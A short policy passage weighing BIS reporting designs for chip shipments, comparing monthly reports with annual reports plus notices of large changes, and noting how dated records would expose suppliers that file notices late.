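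BIS already requires monthly reports for some chip shipments, but officials would have limited time to read monthly reports on everything. If 400 customers were above the threshold, monthly reports would produce 4,800 records a year. Annual reports combined with notices of large changes would produce 400 records and, if one customer in ten had a large change, 40 notices. An official could reasonably be expected to look into all 40 notices.

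Some suppliers would send notices late, or hope that nobody noticed a change. This would be risky if the annual record included the date of each large change, because BIS could compare that date with the date of the notice.
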